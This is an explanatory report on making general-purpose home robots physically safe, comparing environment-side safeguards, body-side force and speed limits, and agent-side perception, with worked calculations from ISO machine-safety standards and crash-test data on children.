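# Making general-purpose home robots safe: constraining the environment or improving the robot

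## What are the two ways of making a home robot safe?

A general-purpose home robot is meant to do whatever chore its owner asks for, from folding laundry to clearing the table. It is a kind of generalist robot, which *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines as a physical AI system that takes a task instruction, for example in ordinary language, and readings from cameras, touch and other sensors, and acts on the world. Such machines are now consumer products. The robotics company 1X has taken preorders for NEO, a humanoid 5 feet 6 inches tall, at $20,000 or $499 a month (Merritt, 2026).

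There are two main ways to keep a home robot from hurting people. One is to arrange its surroundings and prepare the people around it, as factories do with fences, floor markings and training. The other is to make the robot good enough at recognizing danger and responding to it, which is the hope behind robots that run on large AI models. Limits on the robot's weight, force and speed don't fit well in either category, so they need a separate one.

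### A toddler in the kitchen

Suppose a 30 kg robot is unloading a dishwasher when a toddler walks in. The robot is holding a kitchen knife, and there are more knives in the cutlery basket.

The weight is realistic. iFixit lists NEO at 29.94 kg, with a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and an arm payload of a little over 8 kg. At least five things can go wrong:

- The arm or the body hits the child.
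- The child's hand ends up between the arm and the dishwasher door.
- The robot falls on the child.
- The knife cuts the child, or the robot drops it.
- To free a hand, the robot sets a plastic tub on a hob that is still hot, and a fire starts after everyone has left the room.

Factory safety engineers would recognise most of these hazards. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for inspectors from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, covers impact, trapping and objects flying from a failed gripper. Falls are less familiar because most factory arms stand on a bolted base. A two-legged robot needs power and active control to stay upright (it is "dynamically stable"), so switching it off may make it fall. A fall can also release more energy than a collision at walking speed. A 30 kg robot walking at 1.4 metres per second has about 29 joules of kinetic energy,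 but it can release up to about 250 joules if it topples from a standing height of 1.68 metres.

The tub on the hob is a problem of what Sinha and colleagues call semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean. Their examples include leaving a blanket on a space heater and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The robot's position and speed don't show that these actions are dangerous, and the harm may come long after the mistake.

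Three kinds of measure can address these hazards. An environment-side measure is placed in the robot's surroundings or on people, such as a fence, a fixed camera, a no-go zone or a worn tag. A body-side measure is a limit in the robot's hardware or low-level control, such as low mass, a soft covering or a cap on force. An agent-side measure relies on the robot's own perception, prediction and choice of action.

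| What can go wrong | Environment-side | Body-side | Agent-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | A gate keeps the child out of the kitchen | A light arm, padding and low speed soften the blow | The robot detects the child and slows or backs away |
| Trapping | The owner leaves clear space around the dishwasher | Joints yield under a small push | The robot predicts where the hand will go and keeps the gap open |
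| Fall | The gate again; a no-go zone at the top of stairs | Low weight; a wheeled base instead of legs | The robot steps clear or crouches before it loses balance |
| Knife | Parents unload the knives themselves | A gripper that stays closed when power fails | The robot recognises the knife, lowers it and waits |
| Fire | A cover on the hob; a smoke alarm | None | The robot recognises a hot hob and a plastic tub |

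The body-side column has fewer entries towards the bottom. Padding makes collisions much less harmful but does nothing about a fire, and a knife cuts at forces that would be harmless from a padded arm. The other two columns have an entry in every row, but every environment-side entry depends on someone in the house installing, shutting or remembering something, and every agent-side entry depends on the robot correctly identifying what it is looking at.

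The distinction between the two approaches is a little imprecise. A laser scanner on a robot's base that stops the robot when anything comes close is an agent-side measure because it is part of the robot's perception, though it involves no learning and cannot distinguish a toddler from a chair. The same scanner on the kitchen wall would be environment-side.

### Risk, and the order of preference

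The basic international standard on machine safety is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft of its second edition, risk is a combination of the severity of a harm and the probability that it occurs. The simplest combination is a product:

risk = severity × probability

The probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and how well a person could avoid or limit the harm. The toddler lives in the house, so is exposed daily, and has little of the skill, awareness of risk, reflexes or agility that ISO lists as helping someone get out of the way. Designers must also consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is improbable, and with a knife that is death or permanent injury. They also may not take a short accident record as a sign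 of low risk, which matters for home robots because they have almost no history.

ISO then requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order:

1. *Inherently safe design.* Change the machine so that the hazard disappears or shrinks, for instance by limiting the mass or speed of its moving parts.
2. *Safeguarding.* Where design cannot do enough, add guards, which are physical barriers, or protective devices, such as a light curtain that stops the machine when someone breaks the beam.
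3. *Information for use.* Describe the remaining risk in warnings and instructions, with any training or protective equipment that people will need.

The reason for this order is that built-in properties tend to stay effective, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may ignore a manual. The 2010 edition has the same order, according to the guide to machine controls from IFA (2017), the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance.

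Improving the robot and constraining the environment each include measures from more than one step, so they don't correspond to step one and the later steps. Making the robot lighter is clearly inherently safe design. But a robot can also limit its force with torque sensors and software that stops the joints, and OSHA treats that as a control function, which must be reliable, as a safeguard must. On the environment side, a fence is safeguarding, while briefing the babysitter is information for use. A stair gate that parents buy may not even count as a guard, since ISO defines a guard as a barrier designed as part of the machine. The gate is a measure taken by the user, and ISO regards such measures as usually less effective than what the designer builds in.

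Measures that improve the robot itself are the hardest to classify. A sensor that detects a person and stops the machine counts as safeguarding, as a fence does. A learned tendency to turn the blade away from a child is part of how the robot does the job, not a barrier or a protective device in the usual sense. ISO's draft does mention AI, including in its list of causes of hazardous machine behaviour, alongside software errors and component failures.

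So the order of preference is a good reason to start with a light, soft, slow robot, but it does not rank a fence above a good sensor. Designing out the hazard is also not really an option for the knife, because it belongs to the household and is part of the chore.

### Why the task list is missing

A conventional industrial arm repeats motions that a person has programmed. Typically, a trained worker uses a hand-held control unit to move the arm through the required positions, and the controller stores them for playback. OSHA's guide describes the arm's movement as predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay constant.

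A foundation-model robot runs on a large model pre-trained on broad data. It can attempt tasks in places nobody programmed it for, and no one specifies the path of its arm beforehand. One common design is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle such a robot repeats. Sensors measure the robot's body and the room, a model uses those measurements to select an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, and the sensors measure the result.

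In their running example, which is similar to the dishwasher one, a robot has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. Recognising a new cup isn't enough to determine how to grip it, because an image may show its shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain. If the gripper closes on nothing, the estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the movement too late. Finding out which requires evidence from each component. Skills that work under one set of conditions can also fail when the task, the room or the robot's body changes.

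An engineer therefore cannot tell from the program what the arm will do with the knife when a child appears. The arm's behavior depends on the images at that moment and on the training data, and Sinha and colleagues observe that data collection in robotics concentrates on successful expert demonstrations. A model may have been trained on thousands of examples of dishwashers being emptied, but very few with a toddler nearby.

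Industrial risk assessment assumes much more than this. In OSHA's procedure, a team that includes knowledgeable employees lists every task in the job and the hazards of each task, then assesses the risk of each hazard and chooses a measure to reduce it. OSHA calls for a separate assessment even for two identical robots in the same plant, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. ISO's draft likewise requires designers to identify every task in every phase of the machine's life, and it defines a task as something *people* do on or near the machine, such as feeding it, clearing a jam or cleaning it.

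A factory can write down what its robot does and what people do around it, because both lists are short. In a home, neither list can be completed. The owner can ask for a chore that nobody at the manufacturer thought of, and nobody can predict what a toddler will do near a dishwasher. The robot may also learn new tasks after it is sold. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, NEO still relied on remote human operators for complex tasks when preorders opened, and 1X said the robot would keep learning from every job.

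ISO's method still partly applies to home robots. The draft covers domestic use, members of the public with little awareness of the hazards, and the behaviour of children. A manufacturer could also restore the list of chores by selling a robot that does twelve approved chores and refuses the rest, but that robot would no longer be general-purpose. Some hazards can be assessed without such a list. A 30 kg robot falls just as hard whether it is carrying plates or towels, so an engineer can assess the fall once for all chores. The method is hard to apply to semantic hazards because, as Sinha and colleagues argue, nobody can feasibly list the long tail of common-sense rules that a household expects a robot to follow.

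### Safety functions and performance levels

In a machine's control system, a safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers of the main standard for machine controls, lists what a designer must specify for each safety function, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the safe state that the reaction should achieve, and the time allowed to reach it.

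A first attempt at a safety rule for the kitchen might be that when a person comes within a set distance of the arm, the robot stops the arm within a fraction of a second and keeps the gripper closed. The difficulty is finding a safe state, a condition the robot can enter at any time in which it causes no harm. Standing still with a knife in its gripper may not be a safe state, since a toddler can still walk into the blade.

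A performance level grades how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, from a, the weakest, to e. Level d, which will recur, means between one in ten million and one in a million dangerous failures per hour:

10⁻⁷ ≤ dangerous failures per hour < 10⁻⁶

That is roughly one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation. Level e is ten times stricter, and level a allows a dangerous failure probability of up to one in ten thousand per hour. To meet any of these levels, designers also have to guard against systematic faults such as software errors.

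According to IFA, an engineer finds the level a function needs by asking three questions. Would the injury normally heal, or is it irreversible? Are people in the danger zone often (as a guideline, more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long? Could they realistically get out of the way? In IFA's example of a paper-cutting guillotine, the answers are irreversible, often and no, so the required level is e. The answers are the same for the knife in the kitchen if the family is in and out all day, but if people are seldom near the robot while it works, the required level drops to d.

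A guillotine's designers cannot blunt the blade or weaken the clamp without ruining the machine. Instead, they cover what they can, keep the operator's hands out of the way by requiring both to hold down buttons, and use a light curtain to detect anyone else. A dishwasher robot also has to work with a sharp blade, but it has no operator whose hands could be kept busy.

Making the robot's body safer can lower the level that its control system has to reach, because engineers may take into account protection that works independently of the control system when they set that level. If low weight and padding reduce the worst likely collision injury to a bruise, the stop function that guards against collisions needs level c at most. The stop function that guards against the knife still needs level d or e.

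These grades apply to one safety function on one machine, so the total number of failures grows with the number of machines in use. A million robots working four hours a day run for about 1.5 billion hours a year. At level d, that allows between 150 and 1,500 dangerous failures a year of each safety function. Most would injure nobody, because no one would be within reach at the time. The calculation also assumes that the function works whenever nothing has failed. That is a big assumption for a learned detector, which can run exactly as built and still miss a crouching child. DGUV notes that the standard's section on software contains no specific requirements for AI.

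### The question

Which safety measures keep working as homes, tasks and occupants multiply? A measure keeps working if, in an unstructured home, it still reduces risk as much as its designers counted on. An unstructured home is one that nobody arranged for robots, and its layout, objects and occupants change without notice. No engineer visits it, and nobody signs a risk assessment.

The measures differ in how well they work across homes, tasks and occupants. A stair gate works during any chore, but only in a house that has one, and only while it is shut. Padding on the robot works in any house and protects a visiting grandparent as well as a child, but only from collisions. Recognising danger could in principle cover every row of the table in every kitchen, but it is the only measure whose error rate may change with each new room, object and person.

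## How do factories keep moving robots away from people?

Factories mostly protect people from robot arms by keeping them out of reach while the arm moves. The first of four standard methods lets the robot run only when nobody is inside a barrier, and each later one lets it keep running, or restart sooner, with people nearby. All four are usually environment-side measures, because an engineer fits them around a particular robot in a particular place, although some of the same sensors can also go on the robot.

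### Fences and interlocked gates

A fence is a passive barrier, but its gate has an interlock, a switch that signals the controller to stop the robot when the gate opens. While the gate is shut, the arm can run at full speed with a sharp tool or a heavy load.

The main danger is that someone is already inside when the gate closes. ISO's standard for positioning safeguards (third edition, 2024) requires extra protection against an unexpected restart wherever a person can fit completely inside the guarded space. One option is a restart button that nobody inside can reach, so a worker has to walk out before starting the robot. This doesn't protect someone inside if a colleague outside presses the button without looking.

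Factories also rely on training and procedures. OSHA lists signs, written rules for entering and leaving, and "lockout/tagout", in which workers lock the power off and attach a tag before they go in. A programmer who has to be inside with the power on holds a three-position switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing too hard stops the arm. The arm also can't move faster than 250 millimetres per second. OSHA treats unauthorised entry as a hazard in itself, because the person may not know the dangers or which safeguards are switched on.

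### Light curtains and laser scanners

A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and a laser scanner sweeps a beam over an area of floor. When someone breaks a beam or enters the scanned area, the robot stops. Workers can carry parts in and out without opening anything. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the group that revised the main industrial robot standard, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a safeguarded "robot cell" doesn't need a fence.

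A person who crosses a light beam keeps walking while the robot arm is still braking, so the sensor has to detect them far enough away. The required gap, which ISO calls the separation distance, is the minimum distance between the point of detection and the hazard that prevents any part of the body from reaching the hazard before the danger has ended. The calculation uses speeds for walking and arm movements, but not for running, jumping or falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. It also doesn't cover objects thrown by the machine, which a fence might catch but a light beam can't.

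An accident in OSHA's guide shows how much these sensors depend on workers following safety procedures. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor, working as intended, then signalled that the robot could resume, and the robot struck the worker. The possible causes OSHA lists include servicing the machine during automatic operation and failing to consider lockout.

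### Monitored stops

In a monitored stop, the robot stands still with its motors powered while sensors keep checking for people, and it resumes by itself once the space is empty. After many other safety stops, somebody has to press a button before the robot can continue. According to OSHA, a monitored stop saves time and reduces wear on the electrical parts, but factories have to combine it with another collaborative method, such as the distance monitoring described below.

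The method assumes the sensors cover the whole space. If a worker crouches behind a conveyor where no sensor reaches, the readings may be the same as if the worker had left. With a manual restart, the person restarting the robot at least has a chance to look for anyone still inside.

### Speed and separation monitoring

The fourth method lets the robot keep moving while people are present, as long as they are far enough away. Sensors measure the distance to each person, and the robot slows when someone enters an outer zone and stops when they come closer. Some systems also steer the arm away from the person. OSHA says that when safety depends on a reduced speed, a separate safety function has to check that the robot does not exceed it.

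The sensors are usually part of the workplace. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe them as external observer systems built into the robot's work area. The minimum distance comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out in full:

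Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sp is the protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to stop.
- Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes.
- Sr is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before braking starts.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
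- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, designers can assume the person moves at 1.6 metres per second. The distance the person covers before the robot stops is then Sh = 1.6 × (Tr + Ts), where Tr is the reaction time and Ts is the stopping time. The robot travels its speed times Tr before it starts braking. If it then brakes steadily, it travels a further half its speed times Ts before it stops.

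Suppose the dishwasher robot moves its arm at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.3. Allow 0.2 metres for reaching into the sensing field and 0.1 metres for the two measurement errors together. These are illustrative inputs, not measurements of a product:

Sp = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 + ½ × 1 × 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.45 metres

Changing one input at a time, with the same braking strength, gives these distances:

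| Situation | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Robot at 1 m/s, person walking at 1.6 m/s | 1.45 m |
| Robot at 1 m/s, person running at 2.5 m/s | 1.90 m |
| Robot at 0.25 m/s, person walking at 1.6 m/s | 0.80 m |
| Robot barely moving, person walking at 1.6 m/s | 0.62 m |

In a kitchen aisle 1.2 metres wide, anyone at the counter opposite the robot is closer than 1.45 metres, so the robot has to stop. Slowing down doesn't solve this, because if the robot and the person each take up 0.35 metres of the aisle, only half a metre is left between them, less than even a barely moving robot needs. Under this rule the robot also couldn't hand anyone a cup.

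How much working time the robot loses depends on how busy the kitchen is. If someone is too close for 40 minutes of every hour, a 20-minute unloading job takes the full hour. A robot that works while the family is out loses almost no time, but one that tidies up around people at dinner time would mostly stand still.

ISO/TS 15066 allows the system to use people's measured speeds instead of a fixed value. For a cook standing still at the sink, Sh could then be zero, and the gap at full robot speed would fall from 1.45 to 0.65 metres. But Sh has to cover how far the person might move in the next half-second. An adult at the sink will probably stay there for that long, but a toddler may start moving.

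The kitchen figures are also fairly optimistic. For a robot moving at 2.5 metres per second, Himmelsbach and colleagues calculated a distance of 2.9 metres if the operator is walking and 3.8 metres if the operator approaches as fast as the robot, even though they left out the terms for reaching in and for measurement error. They also observed that the monitored area on a factory floor often extends into walkways, so passing vehicles slow the robot just as people would.

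The proposed remedy was a thermal camera that ignores anything cooler than 24 °C. With a narrow-angle sensor, it worked at distances of up to 4 metres. With a wide-angle sensor, a person more than 2 metres away was hard to distinguish from an empty room. Missing a person would be dangerous, because the system would class them as a machine and shrink the safety distance. In a kitchen, the oven, the kettle and, on a hot day, the walls would also cause many false alarms.

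Tests on a real robot exposed more practical problems. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2012), Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used two laser scanners, mounted about 0.4 metres above the floor, to track people around a robot arm hanging from a rail. They pushed a wheeled mannequin towards the arm. With the robot moving at only 0.5 metres per second, the formula required a separation of 2.15 metres, partly because they assumed that a person might approach at 2 metres per second and added a 0.9-metre margin around the body.

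The robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second it was still moving when the mannequin reached the limit, possibly because of errors in the mannequin's measured position. The data links hadn't been optimised, so a commercial system should react faster.

One person could also block the scanners' view of another. The tracker ignored any area that held a fixed object when the system recorded its background. If somebody later moved the object, a person could enter undetected through the space it had occupied, so an operator had to record the background again after each move. Doing this is manageable beside a conveyor, but people move kitchen chairs several times a day. A scanner at that height would also miss a child lying on the floor.

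Even in those tests, the robot stayed stopped while a person was walking away, because the draft rule ignored direction. ISO's 2024 edition improves on this with separate calculations for known and unknown directions of approach, and it also covers mobile machines. Better rules can recover some of the lost working time, but the width of the aisle still limits how far apart robots and people can be.

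Factories can also permanently limit the arm to a speed that would be acceptable in the worst possible collision at that workplace. This is typical where people and robots work close together, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, but it makes every work cycle longer. Because this method allows contact, it depends on limits to the robot's force and speed.

### What changed in the 2025 robot standard

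ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation and use. The new edition took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It replaces the 2011 edition, which Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw in spring 2027.

The revision moved most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification with the rules for collaborative work, into the standard itself. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has an annex devoted to the separation distance, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

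The revision also states requirements that readers previously had to infer. Part 1 used to require only a few safety functions, and by Nelson Shea's count it now requires more than 20. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, it also divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety controls and adds a maximum-force test for Class I robots. Both parts now cover cybersecurity, because an attacker who can change a speed limit can disable the protection that depends on it.

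The third change matters most for a general-purpose robot. Part 2 doesn't use the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that only an application can be developed and tested as collaborative. An application includes the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles, its program and the equipment around it. ISO gives the examples of a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, and a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. The same arm could carry either. The American version of the standard also replaced "cobot" with "collaborative application", according to van der Hoeven in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*.

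By this reasoning, a home robot has a new application whenever its owner asks for a new chore. Folding towels and unloading knives would need separate assessments, even if the robot, the room and the family stayed the same. The standard isn't meant for homes anyway, because it excludes consumer products.

### Cameras that watch the whole site

The newest version of the environment-side approach adds cameras around the workplace to the sensors on the robot. The chip company NVIDIA calls this "outside-in" safety and includes it in Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software. Dotson (2026) reported the package's launch in June 2026 in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*. The following description of how the system works is NVIDIA's own.

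A robot's sensors can't see through walls, the load it is carrying or the people around it, according to NVIDIA's documentation. Fixed cameras can cover some of those blind spots. Software detects and tracks people and vehicles in the video, then turns their movements into simple events. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* describes virtual tripwires across doors and aisles, and alerts when people and equipment come too close. Another component combines the events from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late. A decision program, running on hardware isolated from the main AI processor, then stops the robot, changes its speed or temporarily switches off the robot's own safety functions.

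NVIDIA's main example, a driverless forklift loading a trailer, relies on that last option. The forklift's own sensors may mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. If the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's safety functions and lets it work at full speed. The functions come back on when a worker steps into the area, or when a separate monitor finds that a light has failed or steam is covering a lens.

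The design therefore relies on the environment so that the robot can operate with less protection of its own, at least temporarily. This makes sense in a trailer with one entrance, but safety depends on the cameras detecting the worker. The monitor mainly guards against poor or unfamiliar images, so it may not react if the software misses a person in a clear one. The component that combines events also passes on only those above a high confidence threshold, which reduces false alarms but could filter out an uncertain detection of a real person. Developers can adjust these rules.

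NVIDIA reports that TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, inspected the safety concept for the trailer example. NVIDIA also claims higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage than with onboard sensors alone, but its announcement includes no detection error rates or injury figures to support this. The announcement mentions homes among the places where robots are arriving, but its worked example is a loading bay.

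In the dishwasher case, a camera on the kitchen ceiling would help because it could detect the toddler behind the open door, where the robot's body or the cutlery basket might block the robot's view. But muting the robot's own protection would be much harder to justify, because a kitchen has no equivalent of an empty trailer.

### What these methods take for granted

A factory controls who comes near the robot. ISO describes the industrial environment as a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted and the people allowed in are working adults. An employer can train them and discipline anyone who climbs a fence. A home has children, guests and sometimes a person with dementia, and they use the space the robot is supposed to stay out of.

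Factories can also control where people enter. An engineer can put a light curtain across the only opening to a cell, so that everyone who reaches the arm has to cross it. In a home, people are often in the room before the robot starts work. A general-purpose robot also moves from room to room, so a fixed barrier would protect people during only part of its work. Sensors on the robot's body would let the protective zone travel with it, but the safeguard would then be part of the robot rather than the environment, and furniture could again block the robot's view.

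Factories also have people to maintain the safeguards. OSHA recommends checking periodically that the robot still stops as quickly as it did when engineers calculated its safety distances, and that nobody has changed its safety settings. A worn brake lengthens Ts, so a distance that was adequate at installation may later be too short. A home robot could do part of this work by testing its own brakes and not running if they were too slow. It would be harder for the robot to detect that someone had hung a coat over a wall-mounted scanner or moved the scanner to make room for a shelf.

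All four methods treat stopping as the safe response. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor with nobody in reach, and a factory can usually design the job so that stopping remains safe. In a home, stopping may not be safe for a robot that is balancing on two legs or holding a knife.

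## How much harm can be prevented by limiting a robot's force and speed?

A robot can share a kitchen with people, without a fence or a clear view of the room, if its touch doesn't hurt them. Power and force limiting therefore allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below thresholds for each part of the human body. Because the limits apply to the robot itself, the protection doesn't depend on the layout of the house or on the robot detecting anything, such as a toddler who has walked in.

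Force limiting also works well when people stay close to the robot, where distance monitoring would leave the robot little time to work. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues point out in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting* that force limiting lets the robot keep working, and that it needs no sensors to monitor the room as long as the robot keeps to a safe speed.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) describes how engineers limit harm from contact with robots in factories. Passive measures include padding, rounded edges and elastic grippers. Active ones include sensors that detect an unexpected force and stop the arm. The robot usually needs monitored limits on its force, its speed and the area it can reach, and each of these safety functions has to meet performance level d. Engineers then let the robot hit or squeeze a spring-mounted sensor that imitates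 a body part, and check the readings against the thresholds. They may count only limits that are safety functions. By that rule, they could count a speed cap in the motor controller but not a model's learned habit of moving gently.

### Clamping, impact and the thresholds

If the robot traps a hand against the worktop, the force lasts until the robot lets go. This is called clamping, or "quasi-static" contact. In an impact, or "transient" contact, the arm bumps someone who can recoil, and the force ends within half a second. The body tolerates brief loads better, so ISO/TS 15066 allows twice as much force and pressure in an impact as in clamping, except on the head.

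Force and pressure both have to stay below their limits. The pressure limit guards against edges and corners, which concentrate a small force on a small patch of skin. The force limit is needed because a broad, padded surface can injure deeper tissue or knock someone over even when it produces little pressure.

The two sets of limits have different origins. The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. According to DGUV, the limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below that pressure.

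The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade on the scale crash researchers use. DGUV considered them sufficiently conservative in 2017. A later DGUV report called them preliminary, because nobody had verified them in experiments on people, and proposed replacements based on tests with more than 100 volunteers. The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard still kept the old limits, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

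### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force limit doesn't directly tell an engineer how fast the arm may move. ISO/TS 15066 makes the conversion by treating a collision as two masses with a spring between them, and Zanella and colleagues set out the steps:

1. A robot with effective mass m_R, moving at speed v, hits a body part with effective mass m_H that is standing still.
2. The spring, which represents soft tissue, compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
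3. The kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
4. That energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k.
5. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest safe speed:

v = F / √(μk)

The effective mass is the share of the robot's mass involved in the collision. ISO's rule of thumb adds the load to half the mass of the moving parts, so a robot with 30 kg of moving parts and no load counts as 15 kg. Zanella and colleagues note that this estimate is often too cautious, but that the true figure is higher in some arm positions.

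Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the constants for each body region. For an adult's chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 in an impact. The stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the effective mass is 40 kg:

μ = (15 × 40) / (15 + 40) = 10.9 kg

v = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 metres per second

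For the face, the limit is 65 newtons with no doubling, the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre and the effective mass is 4.4 kg:

μ = (15 × 4.4) / (15 + 4.4) = 3.4 kg

v = 65 / √(3.4 × 75,000) = 0.13 metres per second

These speeds apply when the person can recoil. A trapped body part can't, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's effective mass. The table compares the two cases for the same robot, using the clamping force limit for the trapped case.

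| Body region | Clamping force limit | Highest speed if free to recoil | Highest speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 0.18 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 0.56 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

A robot can bump a free hand at ten times the speed that would be acceptable if the hand were against a worktop, because a free hand is light and moves out of the way. When something is trapped, the robot has to limit how hard it pushes and let go, as well as slow down, because its motors keep pushing after the arm has stopped.

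Making the robot lighter raises the permitted speed less for contact with the head than with the chest, because the reduced mass can never exceed the smaller of the masses of the robot and the body part, and a head counts as only 4.4 kg. Cutting the robot's effective mass from 15 kg to 3 kg would double the permitted speed against a chest, to about 1.1 metres per second, but would raise it against a face only from 0.13 to 0.18 metres per second.

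Softness helps the head more. Suppose the robot's arm has a covering with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, thick enough not to flatten completely. The covering and the face act as two springs in a row, and the permitted speed rises from 0.13 to about 0.38 metres per second. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), which included measurements on real arms, adjusting the formula for a soft skin raised the permitted speed from 0.26 to 0.35 metres per second in one test position on one arm, and from 0.16 to 0.32 on another. For arms with a skin, the adjusted formula was also generally more accurate than the original.

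### A toddler's head at counter height

Factories avoid the very low speed limits that apply where a robot could hit someone's head by keeping heads out of its reach. DGUV advises laying out the workplace so that the robot can't touch a worker's head, even under foreseeable misuse, and never allowing contact with the eyes or larynx. One method is to keep the arm below the workers' heads.

A toddler's head is at about the height of a kitchen worktop and an open dishwasher, so a robot that kept its hands away from that height couldn't unload the dishwasher. If the robot can't reliably tell whether a child is there, it has to assume that any movement at that height could hit a child's face, and move at 0.13 metres per second or less.

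A limit of 0.13 metres per second may be tolerable for some chores when the family is busy elsewhere. Putting away 40 items, with a metre of movement each way, takes a little over ten minutes of arm travel at that speed, compared with 80 seconds at 1 metre per second. But the limit applies to the relative speed of the robot and the person, and a toddler running into a motionless robot is moving much faster than that.

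The thresholds also come from adults, and the Mainz volunteers were all healthy. Crash tests give some idea of the risk to children. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into a child dummy 1 metre tall and weighing 15 kg. The robot weighed 60 kg, or 133 kg with a dummy passenger. At 3.1 metres per second, they estimated a 14% chance of serious head injury from a blow to the head, and a 32% to 51% chance of serious chest injury from a blow to the chest. At 1 and 1.5 metres per second, they found no significant risk of either, although the dummy couldn't register internal head injuries.

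The fall afterwards was often worse than the collision. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, hitting the concrete floor would probably have caused a serious head injury, and this could happen at any of the speeds tested. This probably overstates the danger to an alert child, because a dummy can't put out its hands or regain its balance. Still, a push too gentle to bruise can knock someone over. Older people are also more fragile. The study cites fracture risks 1.68 times higher for men and 1.89 times higher for women among pedestrians over 70.

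Paez-Granados and Billard also modelled collisions they hadn't tested. In the model, the chance of a skull fracture in a child reaches 5% at 1.41 metres per second, which is about NEO's walking speed. Rubber-like coverings reduced the standard measure of head injury by up to 93%. The model also predicts that a robot hitting the head of a child under 18 kg would cause a concussion at 0.15 metres per second. It probably exaggerates the danger of very slow impacts, since an object reaches that speed after falling about a millimetre.

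A reasonable speed limit around toddlers' heads therefore lies between 0.13 metres per second, at which an impact reaches the force limit for an adult's face, and about 1.4 metres per second, at which a child's skull might break. Because the upper figure is about ten times the lower one, better data on children would greatly affect how useful a safe home robot can be.

### Knives, hot liquids and heavy loads

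Force limits protect people from the robot's own surfaces, but a household robot spends much of its time holding other objects, some of them sharp. The pressure limit for the abdomen is 140 newtons per square centimetre. If a centimetre of a kitchen knife's blade touches the skin along an edge a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the contact area is a thousandth of a square centimetre, and the pressure reaches the limit at a force of 0.14 newtons. That is the weight of 14 grams, less than the knife weighs, so a force cap low enough to make the blade safe to touch would also prevent the robot from holding the knife.

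Limiting force doesn't address the danger of hot liquids. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water can scald a child while staying well below every force and speed limit, and stopping abruptly on contact could cause the spill.

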